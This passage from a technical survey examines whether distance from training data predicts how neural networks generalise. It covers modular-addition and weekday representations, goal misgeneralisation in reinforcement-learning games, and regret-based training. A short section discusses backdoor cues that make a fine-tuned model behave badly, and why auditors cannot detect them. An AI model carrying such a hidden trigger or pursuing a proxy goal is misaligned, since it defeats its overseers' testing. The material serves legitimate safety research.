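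The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. If *L* is 0.5, one layer preserves at least half of any distance, but ten layers together are only guaranteed to preserve 0.1 per cent of it, and could stretch it by a factor of up to 58.

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) describes SNGP, which combines spectral normalisation with a kernel-based output layer whose uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the data. SNGP normalises only the convolutions, the layers that apply a small filter across the image, and leaves batch-normalisation layers unconstrained. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), such layers in trained networks had Lipschitz constants of up to about 12. Convolutional networks also shrink images, which can reintroduce collapse. For example, keeping every second pixel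 in each direction turns a fine black-and-white chequerboard into a plain white image.

More fundamentally, *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that the constraint preserves whichever input distance the designer chose, and that a good distance is hard to choose for complex data. Spectral normalisation preserves straight-line distance, which for images means distance between pixel values, the measure that matched human similarity poorly. A network also generalises partly by ignoring irrelevant differences, such as the pose of a giraffe. A better distance could therefore repair feature collapse only if it already separates the differences that matter from those that don't.

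### The geometry of modular addition

Modular addition works like a clock. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 112 + 1 = 0. The distance from 0 to 112 is 112 on a number line and 1 around the circle.

Neither figure describes the network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of all pairs of numbers, and its accuracy on the rest eventually reached nearly 100 per cent. They analysed its weights and found that it represents a number *a* by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, for five values of *k*. Each value of *k* wraps the numbers around a circle *k* times, so neighbouring numbers can land on opposite sides.

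| *k* | Angle between 0 and 112 | Angle between 0 and 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 45° | 6° |
| 35 | 112° | 16° |
| 41 | 131° | 70° |
| 42 | 134° | 19° |
| 52 | 166° | 131° |

If the five circles count equally, the average cosine is −0.39 between 0 and 112 and 0.52 between 0 and 16. In this representation, 0 is much closer to 16 than to 112, its neighbour on the clock.

The network's scores for candidate answers also rise and fall many times with distance around the clock from the right answer. The score for a candidate *c* is roughly a weighted sum of cos[2πk(a + b − c)/113] over the five values of *k*, and this sum explains 95 per cent of the variance in the scores. With equal weights, the average cosine is 1 for the right answer, −0.39 for an answer off by one and 0.52 for an answer off by 16.

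The network's score for a candidate answer falls steadily with distance in its five-circle representation, because with equal weights that distance depends only on the sum of the cosines. With this distance, the law holds completely here, but finding it took a detailed analysis of the trained weights. The law also describes only how the network scores candidate answers. Accuracy on new pairs doesn't fade with their distance from the training pairs, since the network does the same calculation for all of them.

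The right distance varies between networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that simple feedforward networks use many more values of *k* than one-layer transformers. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), changing only the learning rule made a network rely on more values of *k*.

Which inputs count as neighbours also varies between tasks. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a transformer that multiplies modulo 113 has a simple structure only when the numbers are ordered by their discrete logarithms. In the smaller case of modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then repeat. Multiplying two numbers means adding their positions in this list, counted from 0, so the neighbours of 1 are 3 and 5 for multiplication, rather than 0 and 2 as for addition.

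### Weekdays and months on a circle

Language models develop circular representations without being trained on clock arithmetic. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the weekdays and months in calendar order around circles. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces such circles to ordinary text, in which how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. The paper proves that this symmetry produces the circle in word-embedding models.

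There is a good case that the law would hold in such examples if distance were measured properly. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) define the distance between dates of the year as min(|x − y|, 365 − |x − y|), which puts 31 December one day from 1 January. They prove that if the cosine similarity between the representations of nearby dates depends smoothly on this distance, the length along the curve of representations between two dates is proportional to the number of days between them. The law should then use distance along the curve, even if the curve bends through many dimensions.

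However, the model may not use the curve. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model represents months on a circle where they appear in the question, but the circle is missing where it combines August with six. There, it adds 8 and 6 as ordinary numbers, and it later converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant activations from the months question into a plain addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both stand for September.

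Engels and colleagues had concluded from experiments on Mistral 7B and the closely related Llama 3 8B that models compute with the circles. For Llama-3.1-8B, the evidence for addition is stronger, because addition also explains the model's errors. Most of them occur when the answer passes the end of the year. This should make no difference to a model that moves around a circle, where December and January are one step apart, but they are eleven apart in the numbers the model adds.

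Even along the circle, equal steps can change the output by unequal amounts. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, drew a smooth curve through the average representations of the seven weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved a weekday's representation around the curve in equal steps, at an early layer, and recorded the output. The output hardly changed near each weekday and changed rapidly in between, so the response was closer to a staircase than to an exponential.

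The model also seems to leave the space between weekdays unused. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, but naming an early or late hour moved a weekday's representation at most 6.3 degrees towards the neighbouring day. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. When the model had to predict the hour a train would leave, moving the weekday's representation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by about a minute. A move of the same size in a direction associated with early and late times changed it by one to two hours.

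*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reported that distances along the weekday curve roughly match distances in the model's behaviour. Gupta and colleagues argue that this smoothness comes from intervening near the output, where little computation remains to sharpen the response. On the same prompts, intervening at an early layer made the model's behaviour change in steps. Weekdays are discrete, though, so continuous concepts such as colour may behave differently.

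Measuring distance by behaviour would remove the steps. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) cites a proposal to measure the distance between two representations by how much the model's output probabilities differ. The flat parts of the staircase would then count as short distances and the steep parts as long ones. But this fix is circular unless researchers test it on behaviour they did not use to measure the distance.

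Context also changes how a weekday is represented. In ordinary web text, representations of the same weekday were scattered over a distance of about 0.65 times the circle's radius, nearly as far as the 0.9 between neighbouring days. Most of this scatter came from shifts that affected all seven days together, and removing those shifts reduced it to 0.23. The raw distance between two sentences therefore reflects all their differences, not just the weekday. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) concludes more generally that cosine similarity reveals little about the deeper features that sentences share.

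### Behaviour that depends on a cue

Suppose someone fine-tunes a language model to behave badly only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. Two 400-word prompts could differ in a single word and produce opposite behaviour. If a representation averaged the word vectors, replacing that word would move it by only 1/400 of the distance between the old word's vector and the new one's.

Shepard's theory allows sharp boundaries after this kind of training. In Shepard and Kannappan's simulation, withholding the reward for one stimulus caused a steep drop in generalisation right beside the rewarded one. Training a model on examples with and without the cue similarly pushes it to respond very differently to inputs that differ only slightly.

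A single distance from the training data as a whole can't predict when the model switches to bad behaviour. Prompts with and without the cue both resemble the training prompts, so both distances are close to zero, yet the model behaves completely differently. Two distances measured in a layer that represents the cue strongly could predict the switch, one to the examples of bad behaviour and one to the examples of normal behaviour. But an auditor who doesn't know the cue has no examples of the bad behaviour to measure from.

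### Distances that change during training

A network's representation has almost no structure before training. Nanda and colleagues' network represents each input with 128 numbers, which start at random values. At that stage the cosine between any two inputs is usually within about 0.1 of zero, so 0 is about as far from 16 as from 112. After training, the cosine is 0.52 between 0 and 16 and −0.39 between 0 and 112, if the five circles count equally. Distances measured before training could not have predicted which inputs the trained network represents similarly.

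Accuracy also doesn't show when the distances have settled. The network soon memorised the training pairs and answered them all correctly. It then gradually built the circular representation while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped only later, as the memorised answers faded from the weights.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) argues that networks trained on similar data learn similar relations between concepts but give the concepts different coordinates. A change of coordinates doesn't break the law if the distances stay fixed. For example, rotating a whole representation changes its coordinates but not the distances between its points.

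When training changes the distances, measuring them again afterwards can make the law describe the results again, but by then it is too late for a forecast. How much this matters probably depends on the amount of training. A network that starts from random weights has to build its whole representation, whereas a short fine-tuning run may leave most of a large model's representation in place. For example, the distances in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* were measured in the original model but were still informative after the harmful fine-tuning.

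## When reinforcement-learning agents pursue the wrong goal

The best-documented cases of goal misgeneralisation come from experiments published between 2022 and 2025, in which researchers trained small networks from scratch on simple games. These are early results, and Shah and colleagues caution that many of the examples were built to produce the failure, so they reveal little about how often it happens. But because the researchers knew the intended goal and the training data exactly, the games are a good place to test whether distance from the data predicts where a goal goes wrong.

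### The coin, maze and key experiments

Langosco and colleagues adapted games from Procgen, a collection of games with program-generated levels. Their agents saw only the screen's pixels and usually trained on 100,000 levels, far too many to pass by memorising routes. In each game, they kept the reward the same and changed one thing about the levels at test.

| Game | Reward | Training levels | Test levels | Behaviour at test |
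| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoinRun | Reaching the coin | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere within reach | Runs to the right-hand end |
| First maze | Reaching the cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Goes to the upper right corner |
| Second maze | Reaching a yellow line | Yellow line in a random place | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually goes to the gem |
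| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collects all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the key game, opening a chest uses up a key. When keys are scarce, an agent that picks up every key does well, and it comes across keys more often than rewards. At test, only half the keys were useful, but the agent went out of its way to collect them all. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

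### Telling goal failure from capability failure

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted it as a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralisation when it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so they also measured how often agents hit an invisible coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so they may not have ignored it completely. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward.

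Langosco and colleagues also tested their formal definition, which compares an "optimiser" explanation of a path with a "fixed rule" explanation, on paths they constructed through a 20-by-20 grid. When a path led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, the optimiser explanation got a probability of 0.9999. When a path wandered at random until it happened to meet a memorised route, the probability was 0.07, so the calculation separates the two kinds of failure. But the optimiser explanation also got 0.9999 for paths that correctly reached the moved goal, so you need to know the intended reward to tell a robust agent from a misgeneralising one. The paths didn't come from trained networks, and Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

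### Adding levels that separate the goals

Langosco and colleagues then trained more CoinRun agents, putting the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when they did this in just 2 per cent of levels, and rarer still when they did it in more.

Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of coin positions in training. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. This is hard to explain if generalisation fades with distance from the coin's training positions, because a coin near the start is far from all of them.

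The wrong goal was harder to train away in the first maze than in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. One plausible reason is that when the region is small, an agent heading for the corner still ends up close to the cheese and so gets most of the reward. In CoinRun, an agent that runs to the end can miss the coin altogether.

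### Two proxies in one agent

The agents in these experiments have two parts. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation, and the actor learns from these estimates which moves to choose. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 CoinRun images, with and without a coin visible. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

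This suggests that the critic had learned to value reaching the wall at the end. The researchers then made the wall permeable to test whether the actor had learned the same thing. The critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, so an actor that shared its proxy would have stopped there. Instead, the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor's proxy was "move right", while the critic's was "get to the wall", a difference that the ordinary levels could not have revealed.

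Both parts take their input from the same image-processing layers, so a distance measured in those layers would be the same for both, even though they generalise differently.

### Following a misleading partner

Shah and colleagues describe a sphere-visiting agent that is a useful example because nobody designed it to fail. In training, it learned to follow a partner that could vanish partway through, so it also had to remember the order of the spheres. It earned no reward for following itself, though part of its training was to predict the partner's position. At test, the researchers kept the partner there throughout. When the partner always chose a wrong sphere next, the agent scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

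Two of their other examples show more clearly what triggers the failure. In one, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. Agents trained on games of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them, so "collect shields" was a good rule. In games of 200 steps, they destroyed most of the monsters and then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had already experienced play without monsters. They behaved almost identically to agents trained on the full 200, although the test was twice as long as any game they had seen.

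The other example involves no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of a dialogue in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Gopher coped well with one or three unknowns but asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" when there were none. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralised goal as asking at least one question before answering, which differs from the intended goal only when there is nothing to ask. Distance could also explain this result, because zero is further from two than one or three is. Testing expressions with four unknowns would help to separate the two explanations, because these are as far from the examples as expressions with none, but both goals call for the same behaviour on them.

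### Colour, shape and the random seed

In the second maze, agents seemed to generalise by colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by training over 1,000 agents. They consider the original result relatively weak because shrinking the screen image for the agent erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20 per cent of the time. So they built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible and the colours matched exactly.

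Each of 100 agents was trained to reach a yellow line, with only the random seed differing between them. The seed sets the network's starting weights and the selection of training levels. Each agent then played 1,000 new levels. When the choice was between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Most of these agents remained competent, so the seed had changed their goal without affecting their skill.

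Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents don't perceive yellow as a single colour. A digital image consists of three grids of numbers for red, green and blue, and a yellow object shows up in both the red and green grids. During training, an agent could find the yellow line using either. They suggest that agents relying on the red grid preferred the gem because a green line doesn't show up there, while those relying on the green grid preferred the green line.

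This fits a further experiment on black backgrounds, in which agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. Agents' preferences between those lines explained 56 per cent of the variance in their preferences between the yellow gem and the red line. But colour alone can't explain why an agent relying on the green grid would choose the green line over a yellow gem, which also shows up in that grid. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also expected no misgeneralisation when they trained 100 agents on a red line, visible in only one grid, against a black background. About half the agents nevertheless pursued a red gem instead of a yellow line, and the researchers could not explain why.

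They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and a few behaved unlike any of the others. Just one was highly capable but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who tested only a handful of training runs would probably miss such an agent.

The variation between seeds is a serious problem for the distance hypothesis. All 100 agents learned from levels produced by the same generator and faced the same test levels, so a distance between the two sets of images can't predict which agents will choose the line. A distance measured inside each agent might predict this, because a red line would be almost invisible to an agent that relies on green.

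### Small changes and large ones

The agent in the original second maze sees an image of 64 by 64 pixels (4,096 in total). According to Ramanauskas and Şimşek, an object often covers only one to four of them. At that size, replacing the yellow line with a gem and a red line changes at most 12 pixels, or 0.3 per cent of the image. Two ordinary training levels differ far more than this because they have different walls and backgrounds. Any general measure of image distance would therefore be larger for the harmless change between training levels than for the swap of objects in the test level.

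The same pattern appears across the experiments.

| Change at test | Size of the change | Do the goals come apart? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New CoinRun level, coin still at the end | Large | No | Agent gets the coin |
| Coin moved to the middle | Small | Yes | Agent runs past the coin |
| Partner visits the spheres in a wrong order | Small at any one moment | Yes | Agent follows the partner |
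| View of the sphere world turned upside down | Large | No | Agent gets stuck |

A large change can be harmless or destroy the agent's skills, as the upside-down view did. Goal misgeneralisation appeared after small changes that separated the proxy from the intended goal.

One could reasonably defend the hypothesis by measuring the coin's distance from its usual position instead of differences in pixels. But choosing that measure requires knowing or guessing the proxy in advance, because the coin's position is the one dimension that separates the two goals. Even on that dimension, the results with coins in the rightmost fifth of the level suggest that whether training ever separated the goals matters more than how far the new position is from the old ones.

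### Average reward and worst-case regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory on this idea of separation. A level is "distinguishing" if a policy that is optimal for the proxy can fall more than some amount *C* short of the best possible true reward there. A level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets after training.

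Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward over the training levels, but in practice it stops at a policy within some margin ε of the maximum. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training may therefore return this policy if α is no larger than ε. For example, if α is 0.01, ε is 0.02, β is 0.95 and *C* is 0.8, training may return the policy, and it can then fall short by more than 0.76 on average after training. The theorem shows only that this can happen. It doesn't model the inductive biases that make one policy more likely than another.

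The alternative is to minimise worst-case regret. A policy's regret on a level is the highest reward any policy could earn there minus the reward this policy earns. An imaginary adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy is trained to minimise its regret on those levels. In the example, the adversary would pick only distinguishing levels, and the proxy-seeking policy's regret would exceed 0.8. A policy that does the right thing on every level has zero regret, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within 0.02 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.02 on every level, however rare the level is in training.

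This guarantee holds only if the adversary can find or build the distinguishing levels, the reward is correct on them, and the policy can tell which level it is in. If the adversary only comes close to the worst case, the guarantee weakens in proportion. The guarantee also doesn't cover situations outside the set of levels available to the adversary.

It matters that the adversary maximises regret rather than simply minimising reward. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an adversary that minimised reward, walls blocked the way to the cheese in about 80 per cent of the mazes it collected. No policy can earn anything in such a maze, so the agents learned almost nothing. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing it.

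### Regret in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner of a maze. In another, it is usually on a dish. The third is a version of the key game. They set the share of distinguishing levels at zero and at values from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

With ordinary training, the agents pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of levels in the corner and key games, or about 1 per cent in the dish game. These thresholds depend on the setup. In the dish game, the researchers had encoded the dish in six layers of the agent's input and the cheese in one, which made the dish easier to learn. When they encoded both in one layer, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels.

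They compared this with two methods that approximate the adversary. One stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret and trains only on those. The other also makes slightly edited copies of its stored levels. Both usually trained on distinguishing levels far more often than those levels occurred naturally, and in the corner game both prevented misgeneralisation when distinguishing levels naturally made up 1 per cent of the total. When the editing method could calculate the best possible reward for each level exactly, it remained robust in all three games even at 1 in 100,000. In the dish game, training the ordinary method more than seven times as long didn't close the gap with most of the regret-based methods.

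The methods can't multiply levels that distinguish the goals if they never encounter any, so the versions in the main experiments failed when training contained none. A version that could edit levels to move the cheese away from the corner succeeded even then, but someone has to design edits that separate the goals.

The other problem is estimating regret. Outside a simple game, nobody can calculate the best possible reward, so the methods substituted the highest reward the agent had earned on a level. In the key game, an agent rarely earns a high reward by luck on levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low on the levels that mattered. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

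The researchers also tested agents in 122 copies of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. With better methods and more distinguishing levels, agents generally succeeded at more positions, but some still failed at particular ones. Testing an agent with the cheese in only a few places could therefore miss a failure.

### Whether novelty warns of failure

An agent could instead ask for help whenever a situation is unfamiliar. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* studies when this is safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) assumes that a mentor's advice transfers between similar states, a condition called local generalisation:

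|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L·‖s − s′‖

Here π(s) is the mentor's action in state *s*, and μ(s, a) measures how good action *a* is in that state. The left-hand side is what the agent can lose by using advice the mentor gave in another state, *s′*. The right-hand side is the distance between the states times a constant, *L*. If *L* is 0.5 and the states are 0.1 apart, the agent can lose at most 0.05 by using the old advice. If they are 2 apart, it could lose 1, so it should ask the mentor again.

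The similarity-decay law describes how far a learner generalises from its training, whereas local generalisation is a claim about the world, namely how far the learner can safely generalise.

Under the assumption of local generalisation, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives an algorithm whose total regret and rate of requests for help both approach zero over time. The algorithm must be given a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that class must be simple enough to learn. If simplicity is measured by VC dimension, a standard measure, the sequence of situations must also not be too adversarial. Without local generalisation, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the class is this simple and the sequence is not too adversarial.

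Whether the assumption holds depends heavily on how the designers represent a state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of a spot whose risk rises abruptly above 3 mm. Suppose the agent ignores a 3.01 mm spot because it was advised to ignore a 2.99 mm one, and this lowers its payoff by 0.6. *L* would then have to be at least 30, and larger still for spots closer to the threshold. Adding a separate feature for whether the spot exceeds 3 mm would solve the problem, but only a designer who knew about the threshold would add it.

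CoinRun has the same difficulty. When the agent passes a ledge, a mentor who knows the goal tells it to jump if the coin is there and to keep running if the ledge is empty. The two images are nearly identical, but following the advice meant for the other one can lose the agent the whole reward. If distance is measured in pixels, the assumption holds only with a very large *L*, and an agent using such a value would ask for help at almost every step, because every level has a new layout. If the representation leaves out the coin, the distance between the two states is zero and no value of *L* is large enough.

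Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Trinh and colleagues (2024) on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert for the right action, incurring a penalty when they do. The critic's behaviour in Langosco and colleagues' experiments suggests that a CoinRun agent might ask too late. The critic's estimates didn't change when the coin was missing, so an alarm based on them would not go off as the agent ran past a coin in the middle of the level. The agent meets something clearly unfamiliar only at the far wall, where the level always ended in training but now continues, and by then it has already passed the coin. An alarm that reads the layers below the critic might do better if those layers still register the coin.

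Shah and colleagues discuss training several models and deferring to a person when they disagree, a warning sign that doesn't rely on distance from the training data. The colour experiments suggest that this would sometimes work. If half of all agents prefer the green line and half the yellow gem, five independently trained agents would all agree only about 6 per cent of the time. But in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour from every random seed they tried. Five of those agents would probably all run past the coin, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

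## Predicting an agent's goals from the similarity of features

In the yellow-line maze, no distance between training and test images could show whether an agent had learned to follow colour or shape. Brown and Young tried to predict such choices from the sequence of goals an agent had trained on. They used the similarity between features such as "red" and "cross", which they estimated from the behaviour of many agents.

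### Choices between unfamiliar objects

Each maze is an 8 by 8 grid, with a new layout in every episode. The agent sees the maze as an image and moves one square at a time. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal object, such as a red cross, and loses 0.1 points for each move that doesn't reach it. If the agent hasn't reached the goal after 200 moves, the episode ends.

Each goal was a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, blue or red, which makes 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained one copy on each red or black goal, which gave 96 two-stage agents. Another 190 agents were trained with distractors, which are objects that look different from the goal and don't affect the reward, bringing the total to 298 agents.

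Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added one new colour (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond), making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes for every pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

Nothing in training determines what an agent should do with two unfamiliar objects, so it could have wandered about or chosen inconsistently. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

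P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

The agent chooses A 73 per cent of the time if A's score is 1 higher than B's, and 88 per cent of the time if it is 2 higher. No set of scores can reproduce circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. So 24 scores summarise most of an agent's choices across 276 pairs, although this doesn't show that the network computes anything like a score.

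The average score of all objects with a feature indicates how much the agent values that feature. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Agents trained on black goals mostly followed shape, perhaps because the maze walls are also black.

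### How latent policy gradients work

Brown and Young call their method latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8-million-parameter network with ten numbers, called latent variables, and simulates how training would change them.

The method describes each object by a list of ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. If *h* is an object's list and *w* is the list of latent variables, the object's value is

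v(h) = h·Sw

Here *S* is the saliency matrix, a table of numbers that converts latent variables into values for features. Its diagonal entries set how quickly each feature gains value during training. Its other entries represent confusion between features, where training on one feature raises or lowers the value of another. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape.

Going to neither object has a value of 0. The probability that the agent goes to object *a* when object *b* is also present is

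e^v(a) / (e^v(a) + e^v(b) + 1)

The next step is to simulate training on a goal *g*. With no distractor, the agent reaches the goal with probability p = e^v(g)/(e^v(g) + 1). The simulation changes *w* in small steps to increase

J = p + τ·H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the choice, which is highest when p is one half. Without the entropy term, the goal's value would keep rising for ever. The constant τ therefore sets how reliably the simulated agent ends up pursuing its goal.

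The slope of J with respect to p is 1 + τ·log[(1 − p)/p]. Since the log of p/(1 − p) is v(g), this equals 1 − τ·v(g). Multiplying it by the effect of *w* on p gives the direction of each step:

change in w ∝ (1 − τ·v(g)) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀg

Every step is therefore a multiple of Sᵀg, and the steps stop when v(g) reaches 1/τ. If *w* starts at zero, it ends at some multiple c·Sᵀg. The goal's value is then c·(g·SSᵀg), which must equal 1/τ, and this fixes *c*. The value of any other object *h* is

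v(h) = (1/τ) · (h·SSᵀg) / (g·SSᵀg)

So training on *g* gives *h* a value proportional to h·SSᵀg, which measures the similarity between the two objects. This is the kernel formula for a single training example, with SSᵀ as the kernel. The Gaussian kernel's similarities are chosen in advance, but here Brown and Young adjust *S*, τ and a common starting value for the latent variables until the simulated agents choose as the real ones do. These come to 57 numbers, which all 298 agents share.

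### From similarity to choice

Suppose the goal is a red cross, every colour has a saliency of 1, every shape has a saliency of 2, and there is no confusion between features. A shared feature adds the square of its saliency to the similarity, because a more salient feature's latent variable grows faster and each unit of it also adds more value. A shared colour therefore adds 1² = 1 and a shared shape adds 2² = 4. If a fully trained goal has a value of 5, the other objects have the values in this table.

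| Object | Shared with the red cross | Value | Distance from the red cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross | Colour and shape | 5 | 0 |
| Blue cross | Shape | 4 | 1.4 |
| Red ring | Colour | 1 | 2.8 |
| Blue ring | Nothing | 0 | 3.2 |

In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, the agent goes to the cross with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹ + 1), or about 94 per cent. It goes to the ring about 5 per cent of the time.

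The distances in the table are straight-line distances, with each object placed at the point Sᵀh. In this example, an object's value is 5 − d²/2, so the odds that the agent goes to it rather than to nothing are e⁵·e^(−d²/2), which is a Gaussian function of d. This resembles the similarity-decay law, but it describes how the odds of going to an object decline with distance and doesn't include the agent's skill at getting through the maze. The Gaussian form also depends on the saliencies being equal, which they aren't in real agents.

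Real agents are less decisive than those in the example. When fitted to all the agents, τ is 0.698, so a fully trained goal has a value of only 1.43. The latent variables also start slightly below zero. With these values and the fitted *S*, the same calculation gives 58 per cent for the blue cross, 9 per cent for the red ring and 33 per cent for neither.

### The fitted similarities

The diagonal of the fitted SSᵀ shows how strongly each feature drives generalisation. Among the features that appeared in goals, the cross has the highest entry at 8.9, followed by the ring and the plus at 6.1, blue at 4.8, red at 4.5, the diamond at 3.5 and black at 1.6. The diamond's entry is lower than red's, which is consistent with the agent's preference for red things after training on a red diamond.

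Some of the similarities between different features would probably surprise a person. A plus is a cross turned by 45 degrees, but their entry is −1.0, so training on one makes the other less attractive. The entry for a diamond and a hollow diamond is almost exactly zero. The diamond is most similar to the circle (1.3), and the hollow diamond to the ring (0.7). The agents therefore seem to group these shapes more by whether they are filled in than by their outline, which a developer who relied on human similarity judgements would have got wrong.

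Shepard's law also has no equivalent of negative similarities. An exponential can approach zero but can't go below it, so under that law, training on one stimulus could never make another less attractive.

### Tests on new training histories

Because Brown and Young fitted the similarities to the agents' choices, the circularity objection would apply if they had only reported how well the method fits. They also predicted the choices of agents they had left out of the fitting, and compared the full method with simpler or different versions:

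- The memoryless version uses only the last training stage.
- The order-blind version treats both stages as if they had happened at the same time.
- The diagonal version allows no confusion between features.
- The quadratic version also allows no confusion, but gives extra value to combinations, so that a red cross can be worth more or less than "red" plus "cross".

The table gives the average KL divergence between the predicted and observed frequencies of the three outcomes (first object, second object or neither). Lower values mean better predictions.

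| Version | Held-out training histories | Two-stage agents, after fitting only to one-stage agents | Agents with distractors, after fitting only to those without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Order-blind | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Quadratic | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| Diagonal | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Memoryless | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

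The two-stage test is the most impressive, because the method had to predict the result of a kind of training it had never been fitted to. It also best isolates how the versions handle history. With a single stage, the full, order-blind and memoryless versions are the same model, so they should learn nearly the same similarities. Their different errors on two-stage agents must come mainly from how they combine the stages. Ignoring the first stage increases the error by about 43 per cent, and ignoring only the order increases it by 9 per cent.

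When a distractor is present in training, each step also pushes *w* away from the distractor's features. In the example with saliencies of 1 and 2, suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red ring. At the first step, the cross shape gains eight times as much value as red, instead of four times as much, and the ring shape loses value. The agent therefore learns to rely less on colour when a distractor shares the goal's colour, much as the coin agent learned not to rely on the right-hand end when a few levels had the coin in a random place.

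Fitted to all the data, the full method has an error of 0.151. Choosing the best score for every object and agent separately would reduce the error to 0.092, but that takes 7,152 numbers, which can be set only once the agents' choices are known. The full method achieves about 79 per cent of the improvement over equal probabilities that these separate scores would give. It identified the more popular object in 87.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 77.3 per cent for the memoryless version. When Brown and Young considered only the episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects, these figures fell to 79.0 and 71.7 per cent. One likely reason is that the restricted comparison gives full weight to pairs where the agent rarely reached either object, so its few choices were mostly noise.

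### Why earlier goals persist

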